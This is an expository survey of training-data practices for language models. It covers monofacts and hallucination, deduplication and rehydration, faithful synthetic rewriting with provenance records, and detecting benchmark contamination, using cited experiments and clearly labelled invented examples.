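The theorem covers arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover sums or other facts that follow rules. It also requires a huge number of false alternatives. If the only missing detail were a birthday, there would be 364 wrong dates for each right one, and the third term alone would subtract 0.82. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a separate version of the argument for facts such as birthdays, and notes that models seldom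 get frequently mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday.

The theorem's other assumptions are also unlike ordinary training. It assumes that each document contains at most one fact, the training text contains no errors, the documents are independent random samples, and the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely, on average, to be true. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without such an assumption, the error term grows with the corpus until the bound becomes useless. Kalai and Vempala point out that later training can reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated, so the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant.

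An invented example shows how deduplication affects the monofact rate. A builder has 10,000 statements covering 3,400 facts, and cuts the 1,000 facts that occur four times to one occurrence each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that occur once | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Facts that occur four times | 1,000 | 0 |
| Facts that occur ten times | 400 | 400 |
| Total statements | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Monofact rate | 0.20 | 0.43 |

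The corpus contains the same facts as before, but the monofact rate has more than doubled. If the theorem applied in both cases, its last term would subtract 0.07 before the cut and 0.08 after it. The minimum hallucination rate would rise from about 0.13 to about 0.34, with miscalibration and the other small term still to be subtracted.

But the theorem doesn't apply after the cut, because the builder chose which statements to remove by how often they occurred, so the 7,000 statements are no longer a random sample. The example therefore shows only that removing repetitions of facts can make hallucination more likely, not by how much.

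The original 10,000 statements may not have been independent either. If all four occurrences of a fact came from reposts of one page, they were one observation, and 0.20 was too low an estimate of the monofact rate. Removing the reposts would correct the count, but the model would still train on the fact once instead of four times.

### Repeating a few examples to reduce hallucination

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested the relationship between monofact and hallucination rates in very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it. They trained these models on lists of actors, films, directors and dates. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

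They then fine-tuned four older language models, T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They varied how often biographies appeared to produce training sets with monofact rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Models trained on sets with lower rates learned faster and hallucinated less.

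Next they deliberately made the models less calibrated. They trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5 percent of the examples ten times each. With a monofact rate of 27.65 percent, hallucination fell by about 40 percent. The extra copies made the model overconfident about the facts it had already seen, so it generated fewer doubtful statements.

The repeats improved what T5-Small wrote freely but not its answers to questions, which matter more to most users. When the researchers asked it for particular facts, its error rate stayed roughly where it was before the repeats began, whereas without the repeats the rate kept slowly falling. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

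The method worked less well on the GPT-2 models, which have the same general design as today's chatbots. Repeating examples at the end of training made them hallucinate more. Repeating examples at the start reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 percent in the GPT-2 models but had little effect on it in the T5 models. Repeating examples at both the start and the end helped none of the four models.

The paper's introduction reports a significant reduction in hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations, but the significance test in its results section compares miscalibration before and after the repeats and doesn't directly compare hallucination rates. The 40 percent reduction is therefore best read as a promising result from one small model on one kind of text. The researchers suggest repeating the monofacts themselves instead of a random selection, but they haven't tested this.

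A low monofact rate may also have a disadvantage. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with certain properties and changes to DNA sequences. They scored the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more monofacts made more correct discoveries. True discoveries and false statements both come from outside the training text, so a model that stays close to that text will produce fewer of each. Giving up some discoveries to avoid false statements is probably worthwhile for a model that answers questions about tax law.

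### Using duplicate counts to repeat documents

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from the multilingual corpus FineWeb2 and then repeated some documents on purpose, a step they call rehydration. They used the recorded size of each group of near-copies as a rough indication of quality, but more copies don't always mean a better document.

Penedo and colleagues compared the number of copies each document had with whether it passed their quality filters. In French, documents with an intermediate number of copies passed more often than those with none or those with the most. Most of the languages they checked showed the same pattern. A plausible reason is that people rarely copy junk pages, while the most copied texts are notices and advertisements.

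The builders turned these removal rates into repeat counts. Documents from the group size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times. Those from group sizes with above-average removal rates appear once, and the rest fall in between. An earlier scheme by Liping Tang and colleagues (2024) used fixed numbers instead, from three appearances for documents with a few copies to ten for those with more than 1,000. Penedo and colleagues argue that this favors the wrong documents, because the most-copied ones tend to be of lower quality. Fixed numbers also don't suit languages with less text, where all groups are smaller.

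In tests with models of 1.46 billion parameters, rehydration generally improved average scores, even in languages where deduplication had helped little. But the filters measure features such as repeated words and line endings, which don't show whether a claim is true. A well-written article with a false claim could appear ten times if it had the right number of copies. That number also includes repeated crawls of the same page. If the developer trains on the finished corpus twice, a document included ten times appears 20 times in training.

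### Separating witnesses from exposures

One way to resolve the conflict is to remove repeated wording, keep independent statements of a fact, and count all copies of one source as one piece of evidence. Most of the evidence supports this, but removing all repeated wording is too strict. Training on good text a second time helps nearly as much as training on new text, and rehydration improved models by repeating whole documents. A limit on repeated wording would fit these results better than a ban. The right limit depends on the size of the model, how long it trains and how much of the corpus repeats.

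The case for keeping independent statements is stronger. In the Tencent experiments described in the previous section, keeping only one copy of every passage produced the lowest score on factual questions. Independent sources also tend to use different wording, which helps models use a fact flexibly. The main doubt is that a strong model may gain less from each new version, as the research on semantic duplicates suggests. But deleting those versions could remove the only evidence that several people had checked a claim.

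It is sensible to count copies as one source when deciding what is true, but that doesn't determine how often the answer should appear in the training data. The result of Norvale's heating survey comes from one source, the statistics office, however many pages repeat it. If the builder keeps only one page, the result becomes a monofact (a fact that appears only once in the training data), and the model may never learn it. If the builder keeps all four pages, the wrong figure appears more often than the right one.

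For an important claim, the builder therefore needs to count independent witnesses and exposures separately. The number of witnesses, together with any corrections, helps the builder decide which version to include, while the number of exposures determines how well the model is likely to learn it. For Norvale, the builder could choose the corrected figure of 9 percent and include it several times, adding accurate rewrites once verbatim copies stop helping. Each version should keep the sample size and the margin of error.

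Ordinary pretraining does not distinguish independent sources from copies of the same source, so the model's builder has to use lineage records to count the independent sources for a claim. This would be impractical for every sentence in a web corpus, but feasible for official statistics, medical findings and other claims where errors could do serious harm.

Nobody seems to have tested the combined rule. Researchers could test it with invented facts, each shown to a model 40 times. Some facts would come from one page repeated 40 times, some from 40 rewrites of one page, and some from 40 independent reports. A few of the independent reports would contain separate mistakes, as real ones do, whereas every copy or rewrite of a mistaken page would contain the same mistake. Comparing the first two groups would measure the benefit of varied wording, and comparing the last two would measure that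 of independent sources.

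## Adding rewritten versions of the originals

A builder who wants a model to learn Norvale's corrected figure has to decide how to word the extra exposures. Repeating the official report keeps every copy accurate, but a model can memorize a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. Experiments with invented biographies show this, and they are the strongest evidence against training on originals alone.

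### Memorized and usable facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one fact per sentence, using about 50 templates for each kind of fact. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also trained on.

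| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five orders of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

After 540 passes over the single fixed biographies, the model could predict the start of each fact in the text more than 99 percent of the time. But it answered few questions correctly, and more than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A 682-million-parameter model also failed after 1,350 passes, and none of the fine-tuning settings the researchers tried solved the problem.

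To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer with only about 2 percent accuracy until just before the employer appeared in the text, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding facts (a person born on this date who studied this subject at this university) instead of to the name, which is all that a question supplies. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared.

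There were two exceptions. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy reached 86.6 percent with single biographies, but questions made up most of the entries in that mixture. The second exception matters more for web text. Adding another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, apparently because the model learned from the added people to attach facts to names. A web corpus also describes many subjects in varied ways, so a fact with only one wording is probably easier to recall than the 9.7 percent suggests. But the extra text had to resemble the biographies, and adding Wikipedia and books instead didn't help.

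Training on rewritten versions did not reduce how much a model could store when Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in a later part of the series. They showed models each biographical fact 1,000 times, either in 1,000 different versions or in one version repeated. The models could store about 2 bits of biographical fact per parameter in both cases, and slightly more with the different versions. The researchers think a model trained on one version wastes capacity on memorizing its sentence structure.

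They also had LLaMA 2 write 40 biographies of each person and trained on each biography 25 times. Capacity was again only slightly lower, even though the rewrites contained invented details. In the earlier experiments, a Llama model gave one fictional business executive a husband, three children and a vice presidency, none of which was in its instructions. The capacity measure counts only the intended facts, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on the rewrites would also state that she had three children. Inventions that differ between rewrites may do little harm because they don't reinforce one another. A mistake that the rewriting model makes every time is more worrying because repetition reinforces it, as it does a copied error.

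### Rewriting real documents

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that pretraining on open datasets leaves some of their knowledge unused, and that searching the same data at test time can recover some of it. This may be partly because the model saw the information in the same wording each time, but it may also be because the model saw it too few times.

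In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested varied wording in documents that look like web pages. They had GPT-4o invent events, write a fact sheet about each, and turn the sheets into news stories, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They continued training Llama and Gemma models on 5 percent invented text and 95 percent web text, then asked the models multiple-choice questions about the events.

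Training on the fact sheets improved the answers least, although the models had memorized most of the sheets. The sheets were a much smaller set than the documents, so each one appeared more often, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Accuracy also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events the researchers had left out of training. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning what GPT-4o's inventions tend to look like rather than learning particular facts.

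*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter test with real text. The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in a document, then describe how each pair or group of three is related. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for each source token. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text and some general text, then tested it on the questions without access to the documents.

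Training on the EntiGraph text raised accuracy from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Training on the original documents instead made the model slightly worse. Ordinary paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly, and the team stopped generating them at 38 million tokens. The original Llama model reached 60.4 percent when it could look up passages while answering, so training on the EntiGraph text achieved about 80 percent of the gain from lookup.

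Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of rewriting adds no facts but spells out connections that the source only implies. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a new document can link A to C directly. In a simplified model of the process, the share of links known after $t$ rounds of writing is approximately

$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu_k(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

where $p$ is the share that the source states, $C$ is the further share that can be deduced from it, and $\mu_k$ is the fraction of those deducible links that have probability $a_k$ of being written out in one round. The links most likely to come up appear early, so improvement slows and then stops at $p + C$. This model assumes that the rewriter never invents a link.

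The largest test in pretraining from scratch is *Recycling the Web* by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the University of Washington. Their method, ReWire, has Llama 3.3 70B treat each web page as a rough draft, work out its purpose and write an improved version. A classifier selects the best tenth of the rewrites, which the researchers mix with an equal amount of the best original web text. The next table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens.

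| Training text | MMLU | World knowledge | TruthfulQA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best web text | 32.6 | 51.3 | 23.4 | 42.0 |
| Best web text and rewrites | 44.7 | 54.3 | 26.6 | 44.5 |
| Best web text from a pool twice as large | 35.6 | not reported | not reported | 42.5 |

The general average covers 22 tests and is scaled so that guessing scores zero. The improvement on MMLU is large, but the other knowledge gains are more modest. The world knowledge score combines seven tests, including MMLU, so if they count equally, MMLU alone could account for more than half of the 3-point gain. With 276 billion training tokens, the rewrites still raised MMLU from 42.6 to 49.9, but doubling the pool of web text raised it to 47.2, leaving rewriting a much smaller advantage of 2.7 points.

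The smaller models benefited less. The 1-billion-parameter model's MMLU score stayed close to chance, and its general average rose by 1 point. For the 3-billion-parameter model, an equal mixture raised MMLU from 25.1 to 28.5 and world knowledge from 44.0 to 45.7, but barely changed the general average. Training only on rewrites lowered that average from 36.2 to 31.7.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a small model to rewrite web pages faithfully and compared it with methods that prompt an existing model. One of those methods, WRAP, rewrites pages in the style of Wikipedia. The scores below are for models with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 55.9 billion tokens. Guessing scores zero on both measures.

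| Training text | World knowledge | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Best web text | 36.5 | 35.4 |
| With WRAP rewrites | 35.3 | 34.0 |
| With ReWire rewrites | 37.7 | 35.6 |
| With RePro rewrites, 1B rewriter | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| With RePro rewrites, 4B rewriter | 37.8 | 36.3 |

The knowledge gains are only about 1 point, and one kind of rewriting made the model worse. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, ReWire had the best knowledge score, 31.2, compared with 29.8 and 30.3 for the two versions of RePro. Yu and Xiong suggest that ReWire's 70-billion-parameter rewriter adds facts from its own training. If so, part of the gain comes from the rewriter's training data rather than from the source pages. This explanation fits EntiGraph less well, because Llama scored higher after training than the 51.3 percent GPT-4 scored without the documents.

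Rewriting text into a question format can also inflate knowledge scores. When *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) added rewrites in a format close to MMLU's, scores on the multiple-choice version of MMLU improved significantly. In *Recycling the Web*, a different set of machine-written questions and answers raised the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 25.1 to 38.0, while its general average barely changed. A builder should therefore test a model's knowledge of new facts in several formats, including questions without answer choices.

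The results on real text support adding rewrites, but the effect is far smaller than in the biographies. EntiGraph shows the clearest gain, on a small set of documents that Llama had learned poorly. The largest models in these studies have about 8 billion parameters, so the benefit for much larger ones is uncertain.

### What rewrites add and leave out

Nguyen and colleagues allow their rewriter to fill gaps, and they acknowledge that this can add hallucinations. One of their examples starts with a page of spam that repeats the phrase "insert excel into onenote" among random words. The rewrite is a guide to three ways of inserting Excel into OneNote, with numbered steps, none of which comes from the page. Recording the spam page as the source of these instructions would be misleading, because they come from whatever Llama learned in training.

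In another example, the added claim is harder to spot. A clumsily written article about surgery without blood transfusions argues that the approach saves money. The rewrite adds that it reduces the risk of complications from transfusions. This may well be true, but the article doesn't mention it.

Yu and Xiong measured how well 30,000 rewrites preserved the key points of the original text. RePro's rewrites supported 95 percent of those points and left out up to 92 percent fewer than the prompted methods did. But the measure only checks whether the original's points appear in the rewrite, so a rewrite that kept them all and added false claims would still get a perfect score.

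RePro discourages unfaithful rewriting during training with the reward

$$r = 3(q' - q) + b + s + l$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are quality scores for the original and the rewrite. The other terms are each 1 if the rewrite passes a check and 0 if it fails: $b$ for similar meaning, $s$ for the same layout, and $l$ for being at most 25 percent longer. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, removing these three checks cut the general average from 21.7 to 19.5, close to the 19.0 from web text alone. Faithful rewriting therefore seems to help general performance as well as protect facts.

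But none of the three checks compares individual claims. The meaning check compares embeddings of the two texts, and changing 12 percent to 72 percent would probably have little effect on the result. The length limit allows 100 new words on a 400-word page. The layout check does not measure meaning. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reuses the layout check under the name "structural faithfulness" and instructs the judging model not to consider whether the content is equivalent.

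Newer work on rewriting also focuses on benchmark scores. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically compares prompts, rewriting models and source texts, but measures success by average performance on tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. A rewriter that adds true facts from memory would do well by this standard, even if nobody could trace those facts to a source.

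People rarely check the individual claims in rewrites. Yang and colleagues read a few of their source books and checked some of the text GPT-4 Turbo generated from them. They found no false statements, but they warn that generating text from a research paper might produce more errors. Even if a random sample of $n$ rewrites contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. With a clean sample of 300, the error rate could be about 1 percent, or 100,000 faulty rewrites in 10 million.

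### From one report to several rewrites

A builder should start each rewrite from the latest version of the primary source, because losses accumulate when copies are made from other copies. If each rewrite kept a random 95 percent of the key points, three in a row would keep about 86 percent. Real losses are less random. No rewrite of the Norvale blog post could recover what the newspaper and the blogger left out.

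Suppose the builder's archive contains only the first version of Norvale's official report, with the uncorrected figure of 12 percent. The builder gives the rewriting model the whole report, including the town's name and the sample of 250 households, and asks for versions that vary both wording and order. Each version should name Norvale, since repeating people's full names also helped in the biography experiments. A checker then splits the report and each rewrite into single claims and compares them to find any that the rewrite omitted or added. These three rewrites are invented.

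| Rewrite | Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "A survey of 250 Norvale households found that 12 percent, give or take 4 points, had no heating for at least a week in winter 2020–21." | Nothing added or lost | Keep |
| "How many surveyed Norvale households went a week or more without heating in winter 2020–21? Twelve percent." | Sample size and margin of error missing | Revise |
| "High fuel prices left 12 percent of Norvale households without heating for a week or more in winter 2020–21." | Cause added; sample size and margin of error missing | Reject |

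The third rewrite might be right about fuel prices, but the report doesn't support the claim, so the builder should remove it or find a source for it. Checking every rewrite this way may cost too much for a web corpus, but a builder can check a random sample from each combination of rewriting model, prompt and type of source. If one combination often drops margins of error, the builder can fix the prompt and rewrite the whole batch.

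The check can't catch errors that a rewrite copies from its source. It passes the first rewrite, even though the 12 percent figure is wrong, because the source has the same figure. The builder can correct this later only with a record of where each rewrite came from. The record should contain an identifier for the parent document and its exact version, the rewriting model and its version, the prompt, the date and the result of any check. The model's name matters because of subliminal learning as well as factual errors. FictionalQA already uses unique keys to link its events, fact sheets, documents and questions, so parent links are practical at least in a small dataset.

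When a later crawl finds the corrected report, the builder looks up all rewrites whose parent is the old version and withdraws them. The builder then does the same for rewrites of those rewrites, such as a French translation of the first one. Searching the corpus for "Norvale" and "12 percent" would miss the translation and any version that says "about one in eight". Finally, the builder generates new versions from the corrected report and repeats the checks on them.

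One of the new versions should mention the correction, because the newspaper's uncorrected story may still be in the corpus and the model would then have a chance to learn why the two figures differ. The builder should also keep the corrected report in its original wording, since mixtures of originals and rewrites gave better general averages than rewrites alone in both pretraining studies, and originals help guard against model collapse. Withdrawing the old rewrites affects only future training, so a model that has already learned the 12 percent figure may keep repeating it until its developer retrains it.

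## Removing test questions and their copies

Most of the evidence for preferring one corpus to another comes from benchmark scores, which leaked test questions can inflate. Many of the gains from better sources or rewriting are only one to three points, and a leak can easily add more. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 percent on six benchmarks, while the version fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3 percent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that ordinary training records don't reveal such a leak, because the loss falls and the scores rise with or without it.

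### How test questions reach a corpus

A benchmark usually begins as a public page or file of questions and answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open model, lists three ways the questions enter a corpus: web pages quote them, developers generate synthetic data from them, and public datasets include them. People also translate the questions, discuss them on forums and post solutions on study sites. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that paraphrases, solution fragments and discussions can remain after a builder has removed every exact copy of a question.

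Language models that write training text can add copies of test questions without anyone intending it. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a synthetic corpus of 159.6 million documents, the generating model repeated a few GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word. A scan found only 17 such documents, but it searched for matching text, and reworded questions are harder to find that way. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5, contained reworded versions of 12.8 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that benchmark knowledge can also pass between models through lists of numbers, as in subliminal learning.

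An exact search will find datasets that include the test unchanged and questions quoted on a forum, but it will miss translations, reworded exercises, and worked solutions that never repeat the question.

### Contamination inherited from other datasets

Developers often build fine-tuning datasets out of older ones, so test questions that leak into one dataset can spread to many others. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these lineages. They started with 83 popular datasets and had language models read each one's documentation, papers and blog posts to identify its sources. They then did the same for the sources, and people checked the doubtful links. The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. They also searched the datasets for exact copies of questions from five benchmarks.

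Caco-1.3M, a set of mathematical exercises, contained 1,672 of the 4,406 questions in Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics. Its builders had used two other datasets that included 79 and 58 percent of Omni-MATH, but had not added Omni-MATH itself. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, contained 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, so a developer who fine-tunes on UltraFeedback can't use TruthfulQA to show that better sources made a model more truthful.

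*OpenDataArena* (2025) notes that builders often choose contaminated datasets as high-quality starting points for new ones. Builders who judge quality by benchmark scores would be likely to do this, because contamination raises those scores.

Unlike a text search, a family tree still connects a dataset to its source after someone has rewritten every question. But a link doesn't prove that any test question survived. Li and colleagues trace TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems, through four intermediate datasets to ScaleDiff-Math, for which they give no leak rate. Their method also depends on honest documentation. Their search for leaked questions looked only for exact matches, so it will have missed reworded ones, and the true leak rates may be higher.

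### Searching the training text

The usual check looks for n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) that a training document shares with a test question. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. The K2-Horizon team searched for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks and removed 88,625 documents that matched the 18 benchmarks it reports. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for fine-tuning, samples about 20 eight-word phrases from each question and drops a training example only if it contains at least half of them.

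Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index that can search 46 terabytes of web text for exact matches. They split each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the question clean if the corpus contained less than 20 percent of them, and dirty if it contained at least 80 percent. Of 24 benchmarks, 12 had more than trivial contamination.

A question from GSM8K shows how easily a paraphrase passes these checks. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword the question:

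| Original | Paraphrase | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" | "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" | 2 words |
| "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" | "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily" | 4 words |
| "How much in dollars does she make every day" | "What is the daily amount in dollars that she earns" | 2 words |

The longest run of text that the full 52-word question shares with its paraphrase is four words, or about 25 characters. The paraphrase therefore passes the 8-gram, 13-gram and 50-character checks, although a model that has memorized the paraphrase's solution already has the answer to the original question.

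*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* checked its rewritten web pages for test questions with a 10-gram search and flagged at most 0.057 percent of documents. This is weak reassurance, because such a search misses questions that have been reworded. N-gram searches can also produce false matches, for example when two different MMLU questions about group theory share the same list of true-or-false options.

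Comparing embeddings finds more paraphrases, but the similarity threshold is as hard to set as in deduplication. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) found that texts about computer security have similar embeddings by default, which inflates estimates of contamination. Yang, Chiang and colleagues avoided relying on a threshold by using embeddings only to pick the closest training examples for each test question. They then used a stronger model to check whether any was a reworded copy.

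Nvidia uses a version of this method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its program reduces each training example to the problem statement and uses n-grams and embeddings to shortlist similar test questions. A language model then judges each pair, and the program removes severe cases. To test the judge, Nvidia made over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. The judge caught 87.5 percent of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 79.1 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. It wrongly flagged only one clean example. The program removed 20,671 examples from Nvidia's real fine-tuning data, or about 0.09 percent. Even this small share matched 6 percent of the test questions.

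### Testing the model instead

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training text, but they can test its model on new questions or altered versions of familiar tasks. *SHELF* (2026) cites GSM1k, a set of new questions written to match GSM8K, on which some models scored up to eight points lower. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two recent models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. A drop like this may mean that developers tuned the model to a type of task without training on the test itself, or that the altered tasks are harder.

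Comparing questions from before and after a model's training cutoff has the same problem. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's national school exams from 2025 and 2026 and used human candidates' results to correct for differences in difficulty. It found no detectable drop in performance on the newer exams, but reported this as a null result, not as proof that the models had never seen the older ones.

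Stronger evidence comes from models that write out test questions that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models that have not been fine-tuned) several solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. It counted a leak only if the model reproduced another question from the test together with its options or context and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, including a typo, and 80 percent of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and 0.8 percent of GSM8K.

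They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted scores can be too low, though, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.7, which is surely far below its real ability. The adjusted scores can also be too high, because a model may have trained on paraphrases that it never reproduces.

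### How common paraphrased questions are, and how much they help

The most thorough study of such paraphrases is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its fine-tuning data. A training text counted as a semantic duplicate if it posed the same task as a test question, posed a more general one, or supplied the key insight for solving it. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. They also found exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. AI2 has since removed those copies.

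Standard filters caught few of the semantic duplicates:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-grams | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4's 50-character matches | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

It is debatable how many of these duplicates count as contamination. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain. The figure is 100 percent partly because MBPP's problems are so ordinary.

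Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on both halves. Similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference. On MBPP, duplicates raised accuracy by about 9 points on the questions they copied and 7 on the others. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55 to 67 percent, so the model may have learned something useful about programming. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered the score.

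In a more realistic test, they put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, a rate they estimated from MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. Four duplicates is realistic for a single question, but duplicating 125 questions at once made 5 percent of the data resemble one benchmark. Still, if duplicates also improve scores on unseen questions of the same kind, tests like GSM1k, which use new questions in the style of an old benchmark, will miss part of the inflation.

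### Whether the effect fades

Further training on clean text can remove most of the visible effect of leaked test questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) showed a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model several sets of test questions four times, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 points. Continuing ordinary pretraining for 13 percent of the remaining run erased 87 percent of that gain. A few questions leaked early in a long pretraining run may therefore matter little.

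But the effect of leaked test questions can fade during pretraining and return after fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion more tokens and put five copies of GSM8K and MBPP near the start. By the end of this training, contaminated and clean models scored about the same. After clean fine-tuning on similar problems, the contaminated models were ahead again, usually by 2 to 4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked tests, whereas reinforcement learning also produced a smaller gain on related tests that had not leaked. Each gap is small and training runs vary, but a developer should check the finished model for contamination as well as the pretrained one.

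Experiments have given conflicting results on whether memorized answers still help a model when a test words the questions differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models with up to 344 million parameters on copies of MATH, a test of competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores rose close to the maximum, but they fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. In contrast, when Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K questions, its score on the originals rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. The likely explanation is that Schaeffer's models were so small that they could only recite, while Llama could already recognize the same problem in different words. Rewording a test is therefore a poor way to detect contamination in a capable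 model.

### Whether primary sources avoid the problem

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states formally that if every training text dates from before a cutoff, the corpus can't include a test item written after that cutoff. This guarantee holds only if the dates are correct and the fine-tuning data meets the same cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, needed extensive filtering to keep later text out of a historical corpus. They also restricted their fine-tuning answers to vocabulary from historical documents.

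Old books and court records therefore protect against leaked questions, but not all primary sources do. Many benchmarks draw on textbooks, papers or Wikipedia, so a builder who collects those sources also collects the text the tests were made from. For SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia, Xu and colleagues found contamination of up to 40 percent in web text. They searched for the passages, not the questions, so a match shows only that the corpus contains the article. The QVAC team examined 190 apparent SQuAD matches by hand and dismissed them all as false positives.

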